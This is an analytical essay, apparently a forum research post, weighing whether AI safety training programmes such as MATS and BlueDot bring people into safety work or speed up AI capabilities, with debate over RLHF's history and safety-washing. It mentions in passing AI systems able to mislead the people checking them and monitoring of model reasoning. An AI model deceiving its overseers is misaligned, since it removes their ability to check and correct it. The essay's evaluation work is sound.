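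On those figures, the course changed the careers of about 6% of participants. Five out of six of those who ended up in safety work would have got there anyway, although the course may have sped them up or made them better at it. Dividing BlueDot's costs by all 123 people who ended up in safety work, instead of the 20 whose careers BlueDot itself estimates it changed, makes the course look six times as cost-effective at bringing people into the field.

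Other programmes publish less evidence about where their participants end up. ARENA, the engineering bootcamp, could confirm that eight people from its fifth round had taken full-time safety jobs, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of a typical round of 20 to 30. Some participants may have found jobs without telling ARENA, and some of the eight may have been close to getting one before the course. BlueDot has advertised that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without saying what makes a role impactful or how many graduates it asked.

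These gaps are typical. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examines 17 programmes and finds that none has published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two give the response rate for the surveys behind their claims, so MATS's 2024 report is more open than most. All 17 programmes score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and have their contact details, so they could have followed up the people who just missed a place.

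Evaluations also seem to be less rigorous at better-funded programmes. AI Safety Camp, which has run on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, commissioned an outside analysis. This may be because a programme that can't raise money still has to prove itself to funders, which one with a large grant has already done. Kidd has said that Coefficient Giving assessed MATS in detail several times but never published the results. If so, the funder may know much more than anyone else about whether the fellowship works.

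### What counts as a safety job

All of these figures depend on which jobs count as safety jobs, and in the surveys the person who holds the job usually decides. When asked about this in 2024, MATS said that alumni on safety teams at the large AI companies had generally ticked the box for alignment and control, and that some had also ticked the capabilities box. Someone doing dual-use research could reasonably choose either or both.

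An outside researcher would struggle to tell from public records which participants do safety work. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", on a team that deliberately trains models with dangerous flaws to study them. That is safety work by almost anyone's definition, but AI companies give the same title to engineers who make models more capable, and a LinkedIn profile may show only the title. Another respondent was a co-founder of a for-profit safety company, and whether that job counts as safety work would depend on what the company's product did and who bought it.

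Kidd has said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was talking about research, and his analogy was that people are keener to board a plane once they trust it to land where they want to go. Taken literally, the remark removes the distinction between the two sides of MATS's ratio. The ratio is still useful as a count of what alumni are trying to do, but it can't measure what their work leads to.

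Critics would classify some of these jobs differently. In a hypothetical group of 100 alumni, 60 do safety work at nonprofits and universities, 20 are on safety teams at frontier developers, 10 work on capabilities and 10 have left AI. MATS would presumably report a ratio of safety to capabilities work of 8 to 1. Holly Elmore, who thinks that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic, would count the 20 with the capabilities workers and get 2 to 1. Publishing a table of employers and teams, rather than a single ratio, would let each of them apply their own definition.

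People also change jobs. Nanda interned at three places, worked at Anthropic and then went to Google DeepMind, and he has stayed in safety research throughout, but others may not. When a company closes a safety team, as OpenAI reportedly has twice, a former fellow can end up doing product work without changing employer or even job title. A survey taken a month earlier would have counted her as a success. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among the questions his data could help answer, and those figures would be more useful to donors than another one-time survey.

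### What an independent follow-up would need

A good study would try to trace everyone on a complete list of fellows, using public records for those who don't reply, and would report how many it could not find. The people classifying the jobs would publish their definitions before seeing any data, then work from descriptions of each person's daily work without knowing who had been a fellow. They would record the employer and team separately from whether they judged the work to be safety work.

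It would also need a comparison group, and MATS already has one. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked in summer 2026, 126 received offers and 63 did not. Application data predict mentors' later ratings so poorly that many of the 63 were probably about as able as those who got in. If the fellows are much more likely than the 63 to be working in safety two or three years later, MATS deserves a good part of the credit.

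One round would be enough to detect a large effect of that kind. If 75% of the people with offers went into safety work and 50% of the others did, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Capabilities work is harder to study because fewer people do it. If 11% of the people with offers and 5% of the others went into it, that would be about 14 people compared with three, and such a difference could easily arise by chance. A researcher would have to combine several rounds to find out whether MATS makes capabilities work more or less likely.

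Even this comparison would measure only what MATS adds over the next best option, because many of the 63 will go to ERA or to Anthropic's own fellowship. It would also measure the effect on borderline fellows better than the effect on the strongest ones, since MATS is unlikely to have turned away applicants nearly as good as its strongest fellows. The study could therefore miss most of the good or harm that MATS does if that comes from three or four exceptional people in each cohort.

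Kidd has a different objection to judging MATS by how many extra people it brings into the field. He says its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that many of them would have arrived eventually. That aim is reasonable and also easier to test, because a researcher could compare how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to reach their first safety job. In the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months, but publication dates are a poor measure of how soon people find jobs.

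The most convincing design would be a lottery among applicants whom the mentors could hardly tell apart. Kidd doubts this would be worthwhile. He argues that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that with perhaps only a few years left before AGI, a weaker cohort could do lasting damage. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to contacting people MATS has already rejected. ML4Good, another organisation that trains people for AI safety work, recently published an assessment of its results that reports a response rate and uses measures chosen before the survey. It says it will aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

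## Whether the programmes speed up AI development

A training programme could bring powerful AI closer in four ways:

- Its graduates take capabilities jobs.
- Its graduates do safety research that also makes AI more capable or easier to sell.
- People who have come to worry about AI found AI companies.
- Safety staff make a company more trusted, which helps it to recruit.

Alumni surveys count only the capabilities jobs, and these may be the smallest part of the effect.

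### Graduates in capabilities jobs

MATS's ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role implies that very roughly 42 of its alumni work on capabilities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* assumed, using an admittedly made-up round number, that the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers. Adding 42 would increase that number by 0.4%. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, a milestone ten years away would arrive about two weeks sooner.

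The true effect is probably smaller. Researchers partly duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. AI companies also have plenty of applicants, so if a MATS alumna turned down a capabilities job, someone else would usually take it. By accepting the job, she speeds up development only to the extent that she is better than that person. A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Bergal, adds that AI now attracts enormous interest and money from people who have never worried about catastrophe. The programmes can therefore speed up development much less now than they could in the past.

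Averages could mislead here, though. The programmes look for exceptional people, and one of those might matter more than the other 41 together.

Some people defend capabilities jobs outright. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) argued that the work would get done about as well without any particular engineer, but that an engineer who worries about extinction changes what the company believes. Capabilities staff may also see developments that the safety team doesn't, and their worries may be harder for colleagues to dismiss.

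This argument is consistent as long as the engineer claims to be replaceable at coding and unusual only in her concern for safety. She can't consistently say that the harm would have happened anyway while taking full credit for the good. Even in the consistent version, all the benefit depends on her speaking up against her employer's interests.

### Human-feedback training

The best-known case of safety research speeding up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model produces several answers to a question, and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences. Training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

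Richard Ngo, who wrote the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, recounts the history in *What just happened?* (2026). He worked on DeepMind's safety team and joined OpenAI in 2021. According to the podcast Manifold, he worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance team, so he saw much of the work he criticises there up close but did not do it himself.

RLHF began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments. Around 2018 three of the researchers behind it, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, each proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Irving proposed debate between two systems, and Christiano proposed building a capable system out of many copies of one that safely imitates a person. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards them. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on these schemes, and neither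 went far.

The researchers needed better language models to use RLHF on language, and this became an argument for building them. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. He pushed OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2, then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

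By 2021 John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. He argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, and one team member described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Something similar happened at other companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where few people took language models seriously, and in 2020 he and a colleague started work on its first large one. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which Ngo thinks was important for Google's later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper presented a general language assistant as "a laboratory for alignment". Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, and that Anthropic was inventing one in order to have something to align.

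Ngo is a well-placed witness, but parts of his account rest on memory and hearsay, and he has retracted his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. The order of the projects is easier to check than the motives behind them, and it is enough to show that researchers who said they were working on safety built much of what became the chatbot industry.

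### How much time RLHF cost

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought training a model on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

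Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. He said Anthropic was the only company working on capabilities, besides OpenAI, that had set up its own RLHF system, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka believed the $10 billion went more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did, and that a race between Google and Microsoft would make matters worse.

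Two pieces of evidence favour Habryka, though neither is conclusive. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Ngo thinks the larger model had already been trained on good examples, in which case the result would directly answer Christiano. If it was plain GPT-3, the comparison doesn't show whether RLHF works better than training on good examples. The smaller model had also been trained on the raters' preferences, which gave it an advantage when they judged the answers.

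The other piece of evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for unhinged replies in early 2023. Habryka and Ngo both believe Microsoft had not used RLHF on it, though Habryka was relying on another commenter's guess. If they are right, training on examples was not yet good enough to make a product that a large company could safely sell.

A delay of weeks is large compared with what a few dozen graduates can do. With 10,000 capabilities researchers in the world, one week of progress takes about 190 years of one person's work. On these estimates, the release of ChatGPT added the equivalent of 190 to 3,100 years of one person's work. Forty-two MATS alumni in capabilities jobs would need about 5 to 73 years to add as much. One safety project that becomes a successful product can therefore speed up AI development more than all of these alumni's capabilities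 jobs.

The estimates also date from early 2023, before most of the investment boom. Ngo cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Much of that boom might have come anyway, a little later, but someone making the estimate today would have less reason to be confident that the speed-up was only weeks.

This history does not directly implicate the student programmes, because RLHF was well established at OpenAI by the time MATS began, and Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei had been researchers for years. It is relevant because the programmes now train people for the same general kind of research, often under mentors at the same companies.

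### Dual-use research today

MATS and Anthropic both offer their fellows research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, a subject that shows why dual-use research is hard to avoid. A company can train a model on mathematics or programming because a computer can check the answers, but it has no such check for a business plan or a history essay. A method that lets people judge such work reliably would help them catch a model that was deceiving them. It would also supply the scores a company needs to train its next model to write better business plans.

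Ngo thinks this could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of the methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones. In that case they would have commercial benefits but might not improve safety. He has a similar worry about training models to do alignment research, since a model that is better at alignment research will probably be better at AI research in general. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building automated alignment researchers among the ways the field may be repeating its mistakes.

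Irving, who has since left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute, is more sympathetic to this research but concedes that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress overall. He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

The most detailed reply to Ngo came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He agreed that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable, but said this was more or less inevitable because many of the faults customers notice in AI products, such as ignoring instructions, are alignment faults. He also defended starting with RLHF, arguing that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate was helping or only the human ratings.

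His main objection was that Ngo had counted the harms and assumed almost no benefits. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Many also produce something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. The head of the team attributes these advantages largely to companies having built AI from language models, and he thinks safety researchers can claim some of the credit. Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly by luck.

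They were partly arguing about different things. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and doubts that anyone can reliably calculate whether it has. He objects that people who set out to make AI safer ended up doing something else and found reasons to approve of it. But a donor deciding whether to fund another fellowship needs some estimate of the benefits, and Ngo does not provide one.

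The Anthropic researcher did give up one common defence, the "overhang" argument. According to this argument, if a technique that would make models much better goes unused, progress could jump suddenly when companies discover it later, with more money and chips. It is therefore safer to use the technique early and have slower progress afterwards. Christiano, for example, wrote that he would much rather the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that starts from low spending can speed up very fast.

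Ngo replies that people used this reasoning to justify speeding up whatever they were working on, such as algorithms or investment, and assumed that something else would remain scarce. If everyone does this, nothing stays scarce enough to slow progress later. Anthropic's head of scalable oversight agreed that the arguments about overhang seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Researchers can also keep quiet about a discovery, but they get little reward for it. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague said that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed several clear ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published nothing about these ideas and went on with more theoretical work. He thought it would have grown faster and become better known if it had pursued them. Instead it had trouble keeping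 people and raising money, although its funding has since improved. A student who needs publications to get her next job has the same incentive to publish.

### The break-even calculation

A programme's overall effect depends on how one weighs its safety recruits against its capabilities recruits. If one safety researcher offsets the harm done by *k* capabilities researchers, the programme does more good than harm when it adds fewer than *k* people to capabilities work for each person it adds to safety work.

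With eight safety roles for each capabilities role, *C/S* is 0.125, so each safety researcher has to offset only an eighth of a capabilities researcher. Almost anyone who values safety research at all would accept that assumption. The result changes if some safety roles speed up development. If half of them speed it up as much as an ordinary capabilities job and do nothing for safety, then five of every nine alumni do harm and four do good, and each of those four has to offset more than 1.25 capabilities researchers (*k* > 1.25).

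| Share of safety roles that really speed up AI | *k* must be above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.25 |
| 75% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 10.25 |

The calculation should also count only the careers that the programme changed. BlueDot estimates that its course was responsible for about one in six of the safety careers that followed it. If MATS was likewise responsible for about one in six safety roles, but for every capabilities role, *k* would have to be above 0.75. If half the safety roles also sped up development, *k* would have to be above 2.5.

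MATS staff used to estimate *k* at 5 to 10. In March 2026 someone from the programme commented on Bergal's post that it was probably closer to 100, though 10 wasn't "crazy". At any of these values, the programme does more good than harm even if three-quarters of its safety roles speed up AI. But the commenter didn't explain how they reached that estimate, and MATS has an obvious interest in a high figure.

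The usual argument for a high *k* is that safety research has far fewer people than capabilities research, so one more makes a bigger difference. One reader illustrated this with round numbers, starting with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 people to each side, the ratio would fall to 7 to 1. On this argument, even a programme that sent half its graduates into capabilities work would improve matters.

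Whether that follows depends on what makes AI safer. Suppose safety researchers can help only until AI reaches some dangerous level, and what matters is how much work they do before then. Without MATS, AI reaches that level in ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 years of research in that time. With MATS, if progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, AI reaches it in about nine and a half years, but 1,500 safety researchers do about 14,300 years of research. In this case the ratio is the right measure, and the benefit of the added safety research outweighs the harm from 500 extra capabilities researchers.

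By the same reasoning, *k* is the field's existing ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers, 10, because a programme improves that ratio whenever it recruits fewer capabilities researchers per safety researcher than the field already has. If a 10% increase in capabilities researchers sped up progress by only 3%, *k* would be about 33. The starting ratio is also very uncertain. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put it at about 300 to 1, counting at least 100,000 people in machine learning, most of whom do not work at frontier developers. OpenAI then had about 400 employees, around seven of them on the scalable alignment team. Figures like these can support the estimates from MATS or much higher ones.

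The figures support the programmes only if time has no value beyond the research done in it. In the example, adding 500 people to each side also shortens the time available by nearly six months. Extra safety researchers cannot easily make up for that if safety depends on governments negotiating a treaty, or on experiments that take years however many people work on them. And if the problem needs 100,000 years of research, completing 14,300 instead of 10,000 helps little, and the main effect is that the danger arrives sooner. Someone like Holly Elmore, who campaigns for such a treaty, therefore has good reason to care far more about when the danger arrives than about the ratio between the two sides.

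Another commenter doubted that most safety research should count as safety work. Much of it, the commenter argued, keeps current models reliable enough to use. If companies respond by giving the models more power, up to or beyond the limit of what the research can guarantee, the research won't help once systems can mislead the people checking them. The commenter did not accept the most extreme version of this argument but knew people who did, and who would say that far more than half of safety roles speed up AI.

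The headcount also treats all researchers as average. MATS's new estimate is explicitly for the median researcher, but the total effect depends heavily on the few whose work matters most. Such a count would have recorded the work on RLHF as a handful of safety roles. The calculation is a good answer to the claim that MATS does harm because some of its alumni take capabilities jobs, but a much weaker one to the worry that one of its safety projects will become the next RLHF.

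### The founding of the AI companies

The most serious possible charge against field-building is that it gave rise to the AI companies themselves. In March 2026, a commenter on Bergal's post wrote that, loosely speaking, efforts to get people working on existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought field-building had probably been "strongly net negative to date" if one counted these companies, but added that it wasn't clear one should.

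The connection is real in at least some cases. Shane Legg was an early member of the LessWrong community and gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei was the lead author of an early paper on AI safety and ran OpenAI's safety team before he left to start Anthropic. Ngo points out that Amodei, while at OpenAI, helped start the race that he now says Anthropic must take part in. Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT.

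Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs so broadly must also count the benefits broadly. The same efforts produced a community that had long worried publicly about AI, for altruistic reasons, and that people now turn to for advice on it. He thought this might be worth more than the harm done by the three companies. But he also called it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that the overall effect of field-building had been strongly negative, and he thinks some programmes are predictably very bad for the world.

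Coefficient Giving's side replied more confidently, agreeing with Habryka's reasoning and adding that the speed-up had been too small to deprive society of much useful preparation time. It argued that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks more blindly and "with less time to usefully prepare".

This reply compares the world as it is with one in which nobody had built the movement. A donor could instead compare it with a world in which the movement existed but its members did not start or staff AI companies. Christiano could still have published his ideas, and campus groups could still have discussed them. People might have had most of the same warning about AI, with less of a race to build it. Some of the warning depended on the companies, since politicians and the public paid much more attention after ChatGPT. But it is hard to credit the companies with alerting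 people to the danger without also blaming them for bringing it closer.

The size of the speed-up depends on who else would have built large language models. Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI had the money, ideology and leadership to do it. Ngo thinks she underestimates how quickly computing was getting cheaper, which would have allowed other companies to build such models. If he is right, today's AI industry would have developed anyway, and founding OpenAI brought it forward by some number of years.

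The present student programmes caused very little of this harm. The AI groups at Stanford and Harvard, for example, began the year after Anthropic, the youngest of the three companies. A MATS alumnus could still start an organisation, as Marius Hobbhahn did with the nonprofit Apollo Research, but training a frontier model now takes billions of dollars. A graduate would need backers on that scale to start another frontier developer, which makes this much less likely than it was in 2015.

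The appendix on harm in Bergal's original post doesn't discuss the companies. Her examples of harm include empowering people who later make things worse, misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, and putting off people who might have been sympathetic. Speeding up AI is not among them, although the first could include it. Her overall judgement, which takes Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud into account, is favourable, but she says her post isn't meant to set out the arguments against that judgement. She suggests that sceptics look at particular programmes rather than accept or reject the whole category.

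### What safety staff do for a company's reputation

Ellen makes four arguments against safety jobs at frontier developers. One is the familiar objection that safety research helps companies make products and gives them ideas for new capabilities. Another is that safety researchers can't keep up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. If that is true, it counts against technical safety research anywhere, since university researchers would face the same problem with less access to the models.

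Ellen's third point is about competitive pressure. A company can tell a safety researcher to work on something she never agreed to, and she risks losing her job if she refuses. Ellen repeated a rumour, which he said he could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time on Gemini. He also gave two better-established examples. DeepMind had merged with Google's other AI laboratory to do more commercial research, and OpenAI had set up a company and taken Microsoft as a partner. Long hours among well-paid colleagues can also change what a person thinks is safe. A graduate may then end up doing capabilities work without having chosen it.

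One commenter on Ngo's post thought the average MATS fellow was especially exposed to this. The commenter doubted that most fellows now knew the main arguments about extinction well, and considered that the minimum anyone should know before working at an AI company. This is one person's impression, but it fits campus organisers' reports that technically minded members often remain unconvinced by those arguments.

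Ellen's remaining objection, "safety-washing", applies even to a researcher who does excellent work and publishes nothing that helps capabilities. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, persuade politicians and reassure customers. Ellen complained that 80,000 Hours contributed to safety-washing by advertising jobs at AI companies as ways to help with the world's most pressing problems. Its job board included roles in product engineering and IT support. 80,000 Hours removed one listing he had flagged, for an engineer on a company's human-data team, but kept most of the others.

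80,000 Hours replied that it had thought about the risks and disagreed. It said a job at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. Another commenter then asked whether its recommendations made the companies look good, and whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside outweighed that harm.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of Anthropic's reputation for safety. A researcher could ask the company's new capabilities staff how much that reputation influenced their decision to join, and whether they would otherwise have gone to a rival or left AI. If most would have gone to OpenAI, the reputation changed where they worked but hardly affected the overall pace of development. It would speed up AI only if it brought in people who would have stayed out of the industry, or made governments slower to regulate.

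There is better evidence that having friends inside a company kept its critics quiet. Ngo says people took Christiano's thoughtfulness as a point in favour of OpenAI's whole strategy, and Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from the years Christiano worked there. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the safety community's relations with AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Such deference may have delayed public criticism of the companies by years. A training programme that depends on the companies for mentors and hopes to place its graduates there could easily encourage more deference.

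Staff who leave can have the opposite effect. Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings about OpenAI carried weight because he had worked there, and so did Jacob Coxon's when he left Anthropic. The researcher from Prague observed that if Kokotajlo had been more cautious and refused to join OpenAI, he would have had trouble getting noticed. Ngo accepts that he and Kokotajlo learned something useful from working at OpenAI, but says that most of the alignment researchers he knew there became worse at dealing with such pressures during their time at the company.

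Ellen wants the safety community to refuse these jobs together. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs" than have good people lend the labs their reputations. One researcher declining an offer has almost no effect on a company's standing, but a few hundred declining publicly might affect it. Ngo similarly argues that people in the field copy one another and reason alike, so each should decide as if choosing for many. A collective refusal would leave companies with fewer employees who object when their employer takes risks, and programmes such as MATS with far fewer mentors and jobs to offer.

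## How programmes try to keep participants out of capabilities work

MATS takes a milder approach than the collective refusal Ellen wants. It tries to admit people who care about safety, and it expects new organisations to create jobs for them. Ryan Kidd explained the reasoning in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), a reply to critics who thought AI safety was recruiting too quickly. They feared that graduates would outnumber safety jobs, that some would end up in capabilities work, and that newcomers would simply adopt their mentors' opinions.

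### Selecting for motivation

In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places where people who worried about AI already spent time, such as LessWrong, AI-safety Slack groups and the 80,000 Hours job board. Applicants had to know roughly what AGI Safety Fundamentals taught and answer hard questions about the subject. In theory, someone who only wanted a machine-learning job would never hear of MATS or would give up on the application form. Kidd supported this with a survey of how 381 interested people had found the programme, though what people read is only a rough guide to what they want.

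One commenter thought these efforts were counterproductive because everyone already knew AI was a good route to money and status, so people who wanted those things could go into it without MATS. Kidd agreed that MATS could hardly add to the excitement about AI, and the programme had begun to advertise more widely. But he still wanted to select for motivation, because easy access to mentors from frontier developers might attract people with little interest in safety.

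Motivation is hard to test. Anyone who has taken a free online course knows enough to write what a worried applicant would write, and a sincere applicant can change her mind after two years at a company. MATS may also give motivation less weight than it used to, since nothing in its 2026 score for empirical applicants obviously measures concern about catastrophe, though mentors can still ask about it in interviews.

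Kidd also argued that most participants would have worked in AI anyway. The median participant in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth of participants were undergraduates. A doctoral student in machine learning who later trains larger models probably did not enter the industry because of MATS. The argument is weaker for the roughly one-fifth of recent fellows who have no bachelor's degree, since MATS may be the reason an AI company considers hiring them.

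Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. The rough figure of 42 alumni in capabilities roles averages about five for each of the eight cohorts up to summer 2025. The outcome he thought very unlikely therefore seems to be about what happened, although the 42 is extrapolated from MATS's ratio and later cohorts were larger than the ones he had in mind.

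### Paying less than industry

To deter people who mainly want money, MATS set its grants well below what its median participant could earn as an industry intern, though above comparable academic pay.

A low stipend deters only applicants who don't consider their earnings after the summer. Suppose an applicant gives up $30,000 by choosing MATS over an internship. If MATS raises her chance of getting a $350,000 job instead of a $150,000 one by 15 percentage points, she can expect to recover the money in her first year of work. The stipend becomes less of a deterrent as MATS gets better at placing people in well-paid jobs.

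Low pay can also deter the people a programme wants, and it might have deterred Marius Hobbhahn if he had not had a grant. A student with debts or children may care just as much about extinction and still need a better-paid internship. Anthropic's fellowship pays more, so it hardly filters applicants by their willingness to accept low pay.

### Mentors and research plans

A month into the in-person programme, MATS required each participant to submit a research plan that named the danger the project addressed, explained how the research would reduce it, and gave deadlines. MATS told participants to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them, and housed people from different streams together so that they would hear disagreement. Several participants switched mentors when their interests diverged.

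A plan like this should expose a project whose only clear effect is to make a model more useful, but Kidd did not say how many projects the plans had changed or stopped. The plans are also unlikely to catch dual-use research, because a fellow can give an honest and convincing account of the danger and a company can still use her method to train its next product.

MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026, as Kidd reported in the discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The committee that rates applicants looks for good research, which staff of frontier developers often do, so this safeguard probably does more to keep out weak projects than to limit the companies' influence.

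### New organisations and their founders

By May 2023, three MATS alumni had started teams or organisations that could hire others. One started a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit, another started Leap Labs, and Hobbhahn started Apollo Research. Kidd expected more organisations and funders to follow as interest in AI grew.

Apollo, which donors helped to launch, is the best example of what he hoped for. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists it as an alternative to working for the companies. An Apollo researcher succeeds when she finds something wrong with a model. But outside testers need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

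Kidd argued in 2025 that the field had too few founders. Applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, but the number of working researchers by only 25%. If both rates continued for three years, there would be about three times as many applicants for each working researcher. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time.

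Existing organisations can't easily absorb the surplus graduates. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, says in a comment collected in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies* that an organisation may need more people but lack the managers to take them on, and that applicants with excellent credentials often don't quite fit the job. Frontier developers have been growing two- to threefold a year, by Kidd's account, and can pay more. A shortage of independent jobs therefore weakens the other safeguards, because even well-motivated graduates need work and may take it at a frontier developer.

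Oliver Habryka agreed that more people should start organisations but thought Kidd's arguments for it were weak. He saw the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind as the central examples of founders in AI safety. He expected many young founders to end up building vaguely safety-related training environments and selling them to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only just become lucrative, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two.

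Kidd's count is useful evidence, but it gives every organisation the same weight. One successful supplier of training environments could do more to advance capabilities than a dozen small nonprofits do to restrain them. Habryka suggested backing founders who have shown in public writing that they understand the problem, or who have spent a long time under someone who does. That would be slower and would favour people who like to write.

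### Whether growth lowers standards

An influential 2022 memo argued against mass recruitment because it would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd admitted in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he did not really understand this concern. He argued that later programmes could turn down weak candidates from introductory courses, and that funders could cut grants if growth became excessive. He also thought wider recruitment might even raise the average, since most clever people did not work on AI safety. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest and less evidence than he would have liked.

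Habryka thought that some of the people a programme turned away, having built an identity around AI safety, would imitate what selectors wanted or press the field to lower its standards rather than leave. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades. Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that he had felt little pressure from those it rejected.

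The number of applicants per place rose from 3 to 23. Kidd took this as a sign of rising standards. Habryka pointed out that his theory also predicted the increase, since more people were now trying to get past the selectors. Acceptance rates can't settle the question, because a programme that accepts one applicant in 23 may still be choosing the person who is best at applying.

They also disagreed about the fellows. Habryka believed that the typical participant had become worse with each recent cohort, and claimed that half of them could not really explain at the end why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. When Habryka suggested that the ratings had risen because more mentors wanted only machine-learning skill, Kidd said this was basically correct and considered it a strength of the programme. MATS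 had offered workshops and reading groups on AI strategy many times, but few fellows had taken much part.

Both men could be right about quality, since one was mostly describing skill and the other understanding. If they are, that is bad for keeping people out of capabilities work, because a fellow who runs experiments quickly and has no firm view about extinction is exactly the person a capabilities team would like to hire. MATS could test Habryka's claim by asking each fellow to write a page on why AI might or might not cause a catastrophe, and having outsiders grade the answers. The results could not be compared with the fellows of 2022, but they would give a baseline for later cohorts.

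Kidd's argument from competition is less convincing. He noted that frontier developers kept growing after 2022 without worrying about dilution, and he thinks the world will be worse off if safety talent doesn't keep up. Habryka objected that safety does not work like a race for staff. He said that anyone who only wanted a bigger field could send people to Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb many, but he thought this would do considerable harm.

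### Habryka's test

In the discussion of Bergal's post on capacity-building, Habryka offered a rough test for judging programmes by where they mostly send people. He considers a programme bad if it puts them where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming personally powerful, and good if it puts them where they do well by helping others understand the situation accurately. He called this the best short version he had.

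Harvard's AISST does fairly well on the test as a reading group. Members gain nothing there by making a model more capable, and if one misunderstands an argument, another can correct her. The group is harder to judge as a route into jobs. Of the two members Bergal described, one went to OpenAI and the other to Redwood Research, and applying the test properly would require knowing which path is more common.

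At MATS, a fellow's incentive to advance capabilities depends on the stream. A fellow who does mathematics at the Alignment Research Center has little to gain from a better chatbot. One in the Anthropic stream may publish research that helps everyone understand AI models, but she also wants a reference from someone whose employer sells them. Habryka is sceptical of MATS because he thinks it has found a way to connect people with machine-learning jobs, and that the employers with the most money pull it in that direction.

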